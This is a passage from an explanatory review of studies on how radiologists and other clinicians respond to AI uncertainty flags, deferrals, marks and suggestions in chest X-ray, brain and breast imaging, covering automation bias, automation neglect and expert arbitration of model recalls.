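That threshold comes from one task and has wide margins of error, but the same reasoning applies to other tasks. The brain-scan flag described earlier would meet the threshold, because 67% of the answers it withheld were wrong. When a flag covers a large share of cases, the proportion of wrong answers among them is usually much lower, and hiding the model's output on all of them could remove more good advice than bad.

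Experiments outside medicine suggest the same thing. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 210 people to review recorded turns from a puzzle game in which an AI model placed pieces according to a person's instructions. The participants judged whether the model had chosen the right piece. When they saw only the model's usual message and not the board, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements.

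The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece, and an expression of doubt on placements they knew to be wrong. Participants accepted only 36% of wrong placements but 74% of correct ones. In another version, the expressions of doubt were based on the model's own uncertainty, which distinguished right from wrong placements only slightly better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55). Participants responded to these too, but their decisions did not improve.

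The puzzle did not affect anyone's health, and the participants' answers did not affect the game. The contrast still matters for medical imaging because the favourable results in both experiments came from flags that researchers had placed knowing the right answers, whereas a hospital has to place its flags without knowing them.

### When radiologists see an uncertain prediction

A system can also convey uncertainty by showing the clinician a prediction that is neither high nor low. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with or without predictions from a model called CheXpert, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They used a slider to give the probability of each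 finding and recommended whether to treat or follow up.

The model's prediction was shown as a probability, with no separate warning. A radiologist could read 5% as fairly high confidence that a finding was absent, and 45% as uncertainty. The experiment therefore tests the effect of displayed confidence, not of an uncertainty flag in the strict sense.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the team compared each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. This is a reasonable standard, but a radiologist who avoided a mistake that the five experts shared would count as wrong. The main analysis covered two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

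The model agreed with the experts better than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologist's would have reached 0.88, so radiologists could have benefited from using it. Seeing the predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the model's, but on average they agreed with the experts no better than before. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the gap between their estimates and the experts' answers by 4%.

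The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the model's prediction when the model was confident and worse when it was uncertain. This result appears in the August 2026 version and in the November 2025 revision of the working paper, which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) first issued under the same title. The team has since changed the statistical method behind part of its analysis, but not this conclusion.

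Radiologists clearly improved only when the model's prediction was below 20%, meaning it was confident that a finding was absent. They also seemed to do better with some high predictions, but there were too few of those cases to be sure.

This study comes closer than the others to covering all three levels of checking. Sixty-eight of the radiologists read the same patients with and without the model, so the team could see whether their estimates changed and whether the changes were improvements. The team also recorded clicks and reading time as a measure of looking. Predictions slowed radiologists by about 4%, or roughly seven seconds per patient, which could simply be the time it takes to read the numbers. That average combines confident and uncertain predictions, so it can't show whether radiologists looked longer when the model was uncertain.

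### Two mistakes in combining opinions

More information should not make a rational reader worse. To explain why it made the radiologists worse, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability with new evidence. This reader turns the starting probability into odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up in patients with the disease than in patients without it.

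The team allowed real radiologists to depart from the rule by giving each source its own weight:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the model's score) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reader gives full weight to both the model's prediction (b = 1) and their own opinion (d = 1). The radiologists gave the model's prediction only about a quarter of its full weight (best-fitting b = 0.26) and their own opinion nearly all of it (best-fitting d = 0.88). Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

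The radiologists' other mistake was in the likelihood ratio. They behaved as if the model's score were independent evidence, but their opinions overlap with the model's because both look at the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect.

An invented example shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose that 10% of all patients have an airspace opacity and that the model gives a new patient a probability of 40%. The odds have risen from 1:9 to 2:3, a sixfold increase, so the likelihood ratio appears to be 6. The radiologist has already noticed a hazy patch and put the probability at 50%, or odds of 1:1. Treating the model's score as independent evidence would raise those odds to 6:1, a probability of 86%.

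The model scored the same hazy patch the radiologist saw, so the useful comparison is with other patients whose X-rays look like this to the radiologist. Suppose there were 200 of them, half with an opacity, and the model gave a score of about 40% to 24 of the patients with an opacity and 30 of those without. The likelihood ratio is then 24/30, or 0.8, and the probability of an opacity is 24 in 54, or 44%, down from 50%. A score of 40% is slightly reassuring here because the model usually scores real opacities of this kind higher.

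Since the radiologist's own odds are 1, their logarithm is zero and the value of d makes no difference. The results for different readers are:

| How the reader uses the model's score of 40% | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 44% |
| Gives it too little weight (b = 0.26) but allows for the overlap | 49% |
| Gives it full weight but ignores the overlap | 86% |
| Makes both mistakes | 61% |

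Giving the model too little weight is fairly harmless on its own, because the reader still moves in the right direction and only misses some of the possible improvement. A reader who ignores the overlap can move in the wrong direction, as in the last row, where the probability rises when it should have fallen.

The radiologists' answers show this pattern. When the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, their average estimates were higher with the prediction than without it, while an ideal reader's would have been lower. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of being sued made radiologists unwilling to rule anything out, so that they reported the higher of their own probability and the model's. That would not explain why the radiologists lowered their estimates when the model was confident that a finding was absent.

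These results favour withholding a middling prediction over showing it. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, most cases went either to the model alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Training might change that, since many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if they correctly combined its predictions with their own judgement. Radiologists also varied a lot. With the model's help, 48% of them improved on average, so the same display could help some of a hospital's radiologists and harm others.

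### A mammography display with an "uncertain zone"

At the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2026, Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented the system closest to a flag that a hospital might buy. Hall (2026) describes its three zones in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*. The rule-in zone contains mammograms with positive predictions that the system classifies as reliable, and the rule-out zone contains those with negative predictions it classifies as reliable. For mammograms in the uncertain zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

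| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Specificity, AUC and positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) did not differ significantly.

Hall gives the sensitivity as 93% in the summary but 95% in the article. The 95% figure fits the other results better. If sensitivity was 93%, the negative predictive values would imply a specificity about 60% higher than that of unaided readers, but the study found no significant difference in specificity.

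Hall does not report the number of readers or mammograms. The three sensitivities match 37, 44 and 57 out of 60, so the result could rest on as few as 60 readings of cancers. A small sample would also explain why sensitivity rose by 33 points without a significant change in AUC. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital and one of the researchers, told Hall that larger reader studies are needed.

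The test also included far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Unaided readers had a negative predictive value of only 66.4%, meaning that about a third of the women they cleared had cancer. At plausible specificities, about half of the test cases must have been cancers. In a screening programme, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, the negative predictive value would be above 99% with or without the system.

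The study measured whether decisions were correct and reported the results for all three zones together. The improvement may have come mainly from the rule-in zone, where readers learned that they could trust a positive prediction. They might have done no better on mammograms in the uncertain zone. Separate results for that zone are needed to judge whether the uncertainty flag works.

### When the radiologist is the one who is unsure

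*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) compared five rules for combining a radiologist with a model. The uncertainty in the study was the radiologists', not the model's. A case counted as uncertain if the radiologist chose category 0 or 3 on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Category 0 means the assessment is incomplete, and category 3 means a finding is probably benign but needs a follow-up soon.

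Four radiologists in Iran with two to five years of mammography experience each read 300 cases, 60 of them cancers. For each case, they recorded an opinion, saw the model's marks and risk score, and could then revise their opinion. The researchers used these records to calculate the results of the other rules.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 54.8% | 83.6% |
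| Radiologist revises after seeing the model's output | 59.0% | 82.4% |
| Model decides when the radiologist is unsure | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| The more serious of the two opinions counts | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| Model alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

The abstract attributes the 91.1% specificity to the rule that takes the more serious opinion, but the full results and discussion show that it came from the rule that lets the model settle uncertain cases. That rule also reduced recalls from 18.9% to 15.9%, whereas taking the more serious opinion raised them to 25.8%.

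The gain in sensitivity depends on how the researchers treated uncertain answers. In the comparison above, sensitivity rose by almost 16 points when the model's answer decided those cases. In a second comparison that took the uncertain answers into account, sensitivity rose from 67.3% for the radiologists alone to 70.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Specificity rose significantly in both comparisons.

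Radiologists in this study gave an opinion before and after seeing the model's output, so the study could measure whether they changed their decisions as well as whether they were correct. They changed their decisions too little to benefit much. When they were free to revise, sensitivity rose by only 4 points and specificity fell slightly. The gains were larger under rules that took the decision away from the radiologists, but no radiologist worked under those rules.

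The study suggests that a model can help radiologists, at least inexperienced ones, with cases they find difficult, but it can't show how anyone responds to a flag from a model. The least experienced reader was unsure about 22.6% of cases, compared with 13.7% for the group. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues found that a model's predictions helped radiologists who were undecided but harmed those who were already confident that a finding was absent.

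### Whether clinicians struggle with the same cases

Jabbour and colleagues' baseline results support the first objection to uncertainty flags, because clinicians tended to do worse where the model did worse. Without AI, they made the correct diagnostic decision 80% of the time where the model was mostly right, but only 66% of the time where it was mostly wrong. Verboom and colleagues found the same overlap in Dutch screening, where double reading detected a smaller share of the cancers in examinations the model was uncertain about than in other examinations.

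Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which participants followed an AI's recommendations more often when its confidence was high. This is the selective reliance that developers hope for, but displaying confidence did not improve participants' decisions, because they also did badly on the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

Deferring flagged cases to clinicians can help even if they do worse on those cases than on easy ones. They only have to do better than they would with the model's prediction in view. On the same 28 predictions, clinicians were right 66% of the time and the model about 10%, so deferring to them made sense even though the cases were hard.

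An ambiguous X-ray may be hard for both the model and the radiologist to read, which limits what a second look can achieve. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, information that the model did not have, such as the referring doctor's notes and the patient's laboratory results, did help. A clinician checking a flagged case is therefore more likely to succeed by looking beyond the image that the model has already processed.

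### Whether "unsure" reads as "probably normal"

The rise in missed treatments is the best evidence for the second objection. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent. The researchers had tried to prevent this with a multiple-choice question before the AI cases. To continue, participants in the deferral group had to pick the answer saying that the model might or might not consider the condition present, and that they should make their own assessment. Clinicians who picked the right answer may still not have applied it to the cases that followed.

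If clinicians read the message as "probably normal", they should miss more conditions and make fewer false-positive diagnoses. Both changes appeared, although either could have been due to chance. The treatment results fit this explanation less well, because clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as they had without AI.

The clinicians' difficulty ratings are also evidence against the idea that they took the deferral message as reassurance. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated these patients 1.17 on average without AI, 1.20 when they could see the model's wrong predictions and 1.27 when the model deferred. These differences are small, but clinicians who felt reassured would have had no reason to rate the patients as harder. The higher rating is also a sign that clinicians noticed the flag.

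Jabbour and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that the model in their experiment usually deferred on one condition but still displayed scores for the others. A clinician who saw a high score for heart failure might have settled on that diagnosis and given less thought to pneumonia. If so, the problem should be smaller in breast screening, where a deferral covers the whole examination and leaves no other score on display. They mention an earlier experiment of that kind, in which people looked for animals in wildlife camera photographs and deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI.

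They also suggest that a deferral makes clinicians think more slowly and deliberately, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. But survey times were similar in the two groups, which gives this suggestion little support.

The clinicians gave estimates from 0 to 100, which would allow a more direct test, but the main analysis only counts whether each estimate was above or below 50. If clinicians read a deferral as "probably normal", their estimates should fall for nearly every deferred condition, including those that stay on the same side of 50. Researchers could also compare several wordings of the deferral message.

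The wording could matter, because Agarwal and colleagues found an error in the other direction. Their radiologists saw a middling number instead of a message and became more inclined to think that a finding was present. The two experiments used different tasks and clinicians, so the display may not be the only reason the results differed. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that an uncertainty flag will make its staff more cautious in the way it intends.

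Hedging can also make people trust a system less overall. In another experiment that Poelitz and colleagues review, people were less likely to accept answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", but their decisions were no more accurate. A further study found that people's willingness to accept an answer depended more on the AI's past accuracy than on its stated confidence. Clinicians may therefore judge a flag by what happened the last few times they saw it, regardless of what they were taught about it.

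### How the share of cancers can change the reading

Deferral also changes the mix of cases clinicians read, and the mix itself can affect how they read. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, collected 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three breast radiologists read them with the usual double reading and consensus discussion, first without AI and then, after six weeks, with a commercial model's score and marks on screen. Nobody had told them how many of the women had cancer.

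| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Half the women had cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half the women had cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The original radiologists had read the same mammograms among thousands of normal ones. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the study and unconsciously became quicker to recall. This is plausible, but the two groups were different people working under different conditions. The original radiologists knew about any symptoms and earlier biopsies, which the study's readers did not, and only the original radiologists' recalls put real women through an anxious wait.

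Adding AI then moved the readers' decisions closer to those of ordinary screening. The researchers had set the model's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in a normal screening population. With the model's output, the readers recalled far fewer healthy women, but they also missed 39 cancers they had found before and found only 16 they had previously missed, a net loss of 23. The study measured changed decisions and whether they were correct. It also recorded reading times, and the average fell from 21 seconds per examination to 13 with AI, which suggests that the readers looked less when they had the model's output.

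Most deferred mammograms will not show cancer, and on some lists the cancer rate will hardly differ from the usual screening rate. In Verboom and colleagues' study, cancer was about equally common in certain and uncertain examinations. A system that defers according to the score could raise or lower the rate. Suppose 7 in 1,000 women have cancer and the model clears 600 women, none of whom has it. The remaining 400 include all 7 cancers, a rate of 17.5 per 1,000. But if the model also recalls 50 women without a radiologist's review, including 5 with cancer, the radiologists read the other 350 examinations, which include 2 cancers, or 5.7 per 1,000.

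If readers adjust to the cases they see, the first arrangement would make them somewhat more likely to recall women, and the second somewhat less likely. The change would probably be much smaller than in the Swedish experiment and take longer to appear. In the experiment, half the mammograms came from women with cancer. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms in a session would see about one cancer every three sessions in ordinary screening, and slightly less than one per session at a rate of 17.5 per 1,000.

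## What clinicians do when the model is wrong and gives no warning

Every uncertainty flag misses some of the model's errors. The brain-scan flag described earlier missed 22 of 34, and clinicians would have to catch those without help. They might even do worse than clinicians who have no flags, because someone who knows that the system marks doubtful results could assume an unmarked result is safe.

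### Whether a missing flag reassures

No published experiment appears to have tested that second effect directly. Researchers could do so by showing two groups of clinicians the same wrong, unflagged results, with only one group seeing flags on other cases. If that group followed the wrong results more often, the missing flag would be the likely reason.

Jabbour and colleagues' deferral experiment came close to this design. Both groups saw the same 107 predictions, about 10 of them wrong, but only one group knew that the model withheld predictions it classed as unreliable. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 107 predictions they saw. However, a 20-point fall in accuracy on the 10 wrong predictions would have lowered a group's average by only about two points, so the averages can't rule out a harmful effect.

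Hall (2026) described a three-zone mammography display in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*. The display labels some negative predictions as reliable, which goes further than omitting a flag. Readers using it found 95% of the cancers, so they can't have missed many in the zone labeled reliable. They may have caught the model's errors there, or the model may have made almost none. Distinguishing the two would require a separate count of the cancers in that zone.

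Researchers have more closely studied findings that AI fails to flag. When a system that marks suspicious areas misses a cancer, it leaves that area unmarked, and a reader may assume the area is clear.

### Cancers without a mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system made by Lunit. The system scored regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored at least 10. The team chose many cases that the AI got wrong. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

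On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, which is about 10 cancers found alone and five or six with the AI. The readers and cancers were the same in both conditions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the fall. AuntMinnie gives the p value as 0.002, the smallest the team's statistical test can produce with 10 readers. It occurs only when every reader changes in the same direction, so all 10 must have found fewer of these cancers with the AI.

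Readers' eye movements changed much less. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search, but such a small reduction seems unlikely to explain why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found alone. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark, but a fixation rate for the whole case can't show whether they looked at it.

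Reports also differ on whether readers looked more briefly at the missed cancers. AuntMinnie reports shorter fixations (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56) for these cancers, but Taib and colleagues, in their own abstract, and Hall report them for the false marks. The evidence that readers looked more briefly at the missed cancers is therefore weak.

The false marks did not lead to more recalls. Among the 14 healthy women with false marks, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. For one of these women, six of the 10 readers marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it, even though the AI had placed three marks. Those marks had low scores of 35, 35 and 10, which may have reassured the readers.

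Readers therefore recalled fewer women in both groups of difficult cases. They always used the AI in the second round, so a general shift towards fewer recalls could explain part of the lost sensitivity. A comparison group that read the mammograms twice without AI would show how much.

Matsumoto and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment included 12 images with a nodule and no box. One radiologist found eight of these nodules in the session without boxes but only two in the session with them. The other two found slightly more with boxes (eight instead of seven, and seven instead of five). All three knew that the boxes had a nominal sensitivity of 80%, so they had reason to expect misses. The first radiologist agreed with the display on 95% of images, compared with 71% and 77% for the others, and was by far the fastest reader. With three readers, this is only a hint that the effect differs widely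 between people.

AI marks elsewhere on the image may also make radiologists less likely to notice a cancer that the AI missed. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists with AI support looked less at the rest of the breast, where a missed cancer would be.

### Wrong suggestions and false marks

Automation bias means following a machine's output despite contrary evidence the person could have seen. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested it with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category after a suggested category appeared on screen. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

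| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because correct suggestions probably raised the first column and the comparison has no readings without a suggestion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) found that residents reading alone chose the same category as experts in only 46.6% of readings. If the inexperienced radiologists would have done about as well alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 27 points instead of 60. That is still a large drop, though a wrong category doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

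In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. They read each scan with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark.

Without AI, the three inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked vessels "certainly" free of an aneurysm 19 times out of 30. With the marks on screen, they did so seven times, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21. The three moderately experienced readers gave the "certainly" free rating 18 times without the marks and 14 times with them, a change that could be due to chance. The three very experienced readers gave it 19 times in both cases.

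Most of the ratings that rose had started at "certainly not present", so the marks changed opinions readers had been confident in. Two readers also said they would feel obliged to recommend follow-up for a mark they didn't believe, because of possible legal consequences. In such a case, the radiologist may have cross-checked the image properly and still followed the AI.

Similarly, residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI risk estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category. A study that scored only the category would have counted those cases as correct.

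### Changing an answer and becoming surer of it

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. Each person got up to three examinations from a set of 21. They first answered without the model's help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model, and then its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

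| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Said the model's diagnosis changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Change in accuracy when the model was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy when the model was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

The qualified radiographers gained at least as much from correct output and lost less from wrong output, but the losses were not statistically significant. The first answers covered single images and the final ones covered whole examinations, so part of each change may come from that difference. Most participants used a phone or a home computer, and only 3% had a diagnostic workstation.

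An uncertainty flag based on entropy could have caught one of the model's errors but not another. The model reported an abnormality in a healthy patient with 65.2% confidence (an entropy of 0.93 bits), which many cut-offs would flag. In another patient, it missed an abnormality with 99.3% confidence (0.06 bits), which no sensible cut-off would flag. Showing clinicians the 99.3% figure would have made that wrong answer more persuasive, although Dratsch suggested in an RSNA press release that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias.

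Cîrlig and colleagues studied confidence as well as decisions. Ten residents with three to 12 months of breast imaging experience read 112 examinations alone. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with their own first answers and the output of a commercial system. Across 2,230 readings, they changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7%, became more confident in 16.7% and became less confident in 2.6%.

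In 325 readings, only the resident's confidence changed. Residents attributed 271 of these changes (83.4%) to trust in the AI over their initial judgement, and only 18 to the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. Cîrlig and colleagues did not record whether residents re-examined the images, which were on screen throughout, so these answers suggest but do not establish that the AI reassured residents without a second look. The form's only other option was "other/unclear", which left no suitable answer for a resident who re-examined the image, found nothing new and felt surer. Reading a case a second time can also raise confidence, and no group reread the cases without AI for comparison.

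The study also gives some evidence about how residents respond when the AI reports no findings. In those cases, they lowered their category 67 times and raised it 12 times. The AI analysed only two-dimensional mammograms, whereas the residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. Some residents may therefore have been reassured by a system that had less information than they did. Of all the category changes in the study, 60.6% moved towards the experts' answer and 37.0% away from it.

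### How far the laboratory results apply in practice

These experiments differ in how artificial they were:

| Study | Readers | Source of the AI output | Cases with wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | Commercial system | 28 of 60 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | Simulated by researchers | 12 of 50 |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | Commercial system | 10 of 20 |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 | Model trained for research | 9 of 21 |
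| Cîrlig and colleagues | 10 | Commercial system | Consecutive patients, not selected for errors |

It is fair to object that Dratsch and colleagues' study used simulation, but similar effects appeared with commercial systems. The high error rates are a bigger problem. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews both mammography experiments and concludes that they show radiologists are susceptible to wrong or missing prompts, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

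Frequent errors could distort the results in either direction, because they give readers more chances to be misled but may also make them suspicious. In Rainey and colleagues' study, average trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale, although nobody told participants which outputs were wrong. A radiologist whose system has been right for months may be less guarded. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

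The total harm also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a system marks 90 of 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity for the other 10 falls from 71% to 39%. Readers would miss about three more of those 10, but if the marks helped them find four more of the 90, they would still find more cancers overall.

The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard double reading. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, with no significant difference in interval cancers (1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000). Any automation bias in that programme did not cancel out the benefit. The trial can't show how many of the cancers the AI missed would have been found by readers working without it.

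Readers don't always favour the AI, either. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI rather than from a colleague. The AI in that study had lower specificity than the human first readers, so more of its errors may have been false alarms, which could be easier to correct than missed cancers.

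*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) uses a stricter measure of automation bias and also reports a smaller figure. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct independent judgement at a rate of 7%, though AI improved performance overall. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make their effects worse, which matters for radiologists with long lists of scans to read.

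The samples are small and no patient depended on the answers, so the percentages are not suitable for a hospital's risk estimate. But the studies still support the direction of the effect, because wrong output pulled some readers towards the wrong answer in several kinds of imaging, with both real and simulated systems. The evidence that a missing mark does the same is more limited. It comes mainly from Taib and colleagues' 10 readers, though their results were consistent.

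### What experience changes

Experience seems to protect readers better against false marks than against missing ones. Kim and colleagues' very experienced readers were not swayed by false marks. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more often than less experienced readers did, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Aubreville also found that professional experience was associated with less reliance on AI.

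Taib and colleagues' readers were also experienced, and false marks did not increase their recalls, but all of them found fewer of the unmarked cancers. Experience may still have reduced the effect, since the study had no inexperienced group for comparison. In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, the reader who lost six nodules had five years' experience, while the reader with one year lost none overall.

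A likely reason for the difference is that a false mark directs the reader to one place, where an expert can recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel or an overlapping rib. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check, so the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as if the AI were not there. The reader has to do this on every case, because nothing distinguishes the ones the AI got wrong.

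Some radiologists may not see the need to check for findings the model missed. Many of those in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the system for high sensitivity, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss. Kim and colleagues chose the scans to test false marks, so the experiment did not test whether that trust was safe.

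## How often expert readers overrule a model when they review its findings

Breast screening shows on a large scale how experts respond to false marks, each of which gives them one specific place to examine. These marks flag findings rather than uncertainty, but they are still useful evidence about checking because several programmes and trials require a person to review them and record the decision. Uncertainty flags don't yet have a comparable record.

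A reader overrules the model by deciding not to recall a woman when the model's result favoured recall. This is correct if she has no cancer and harmful if she does. Telling the two apart can take years of follow-up, which most of these studies don't yet have.

### An arbitration study with long follow-up

Warren and colleagues tested Google's model as a replacement for the second reader, using mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. The researchers knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The human arm used the recall decisions of the two original readers, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decisions with the model's. New pairs of readers then arbitrated 3,449 cases in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

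The 22 arbitrators had an average of 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before. They trained with a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed the model's decision and the right answer. In the AI arm, each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then saw the model's boxes and the first reader's opinion together. They had to go through a full sequence of views before deciding. The study measured whether they decided correctly after this required review.

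The table shows the results before and after arbitration. The "before" columns count a woman as recalled if either reader, human or model, marked her for recall.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity for cancers found at that screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity for interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
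| Sensitivity for cancers found at the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity for all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

As intended, arbitration reduced false recalls in the AI arm, from 11.8% of healthy women to 3.2%, slightly below the human arm's final rate. But the AI arm's lead in sensitivity also shrank, from 9.7 percentage points to 1.2, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. After arbitration, the AI arm had detected 356 of the 723 cancers and the human arm 347. The model could therefore replace a reader without making the results worse, but arbitration removed most of the earlier detection that the model seemed to offer.

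Arbitration also overruled human readers. By the percentages in the table, at least one original reader had wanted to recall 51 women whose cancers were found later, and arbitration rejected 30 of those recalls. In a programme with only human readers, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that women whose mammograms were discussed and dismissed at a consensus meeting had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both readers had cleared. Arbitration therefore leads to some harmful overruling whether or not a model is involved.

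### Which recalls the readers overruled

Warren and colleagues' figures let readers compare how often the arbitrators overruled the model in three groups of women. The approximate numbers come from the share of women with at least one box, because a box appears only when its score is above the operating point.

| Result of follow-up | Women the model recalled | Recalls overruled | Share overruled |
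|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screen | About 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | About 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbitrators rarely dismissed a cancer that the original screening had found. The first human reader had often favoured recall in those cases too, and the arbitrators could see that opinion, so the 4% does not reflect their response to the model alone.

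When the cancer was found only later, the expert readers overruled the model about as often as they did for healthy women. They were good at telling visible cancers from everything else, but the model's boxes did not help them tell a hidden cancer from a false alarm.

Some of the model's correct recalls were probably luck. It recalled 7% of healthy women, so it would have recalled about 7% of the 371 women later diagnosed with cancer even if their mammograms contained no trace of disease. That would account for about 26 of its 105 correct recalls.

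### The 93 cancers behind overruled recalls

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screen found 52. Independent experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women. The model had marked only the cancer in 24 women, and the cancer plus at least one other area in 20. In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another. In the other 36, it had not marked the cancer correctly.

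The model was right to suggest recalling those 36 women, but its boxes marked the wrong places. Two readers who examined the boxes carefully and found harmless tissue would have had good reason to dismiss them. The 24 women with a single correct mark are the clearest missed opportunities, though the cancer may still have been too faint for a person to recognise.

False boxes may also have made the correct ones less convincing. The overruled cancer cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

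Earlier mammograms probably contributed as well. They were available for 75.3% of the 93 women but only 50.5% of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can look unchanged too. Where earlier images existed, readers said the images had changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cancer cases, compared with 60.0% of all such cases. (The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures.) That gap is small, so earlier images are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

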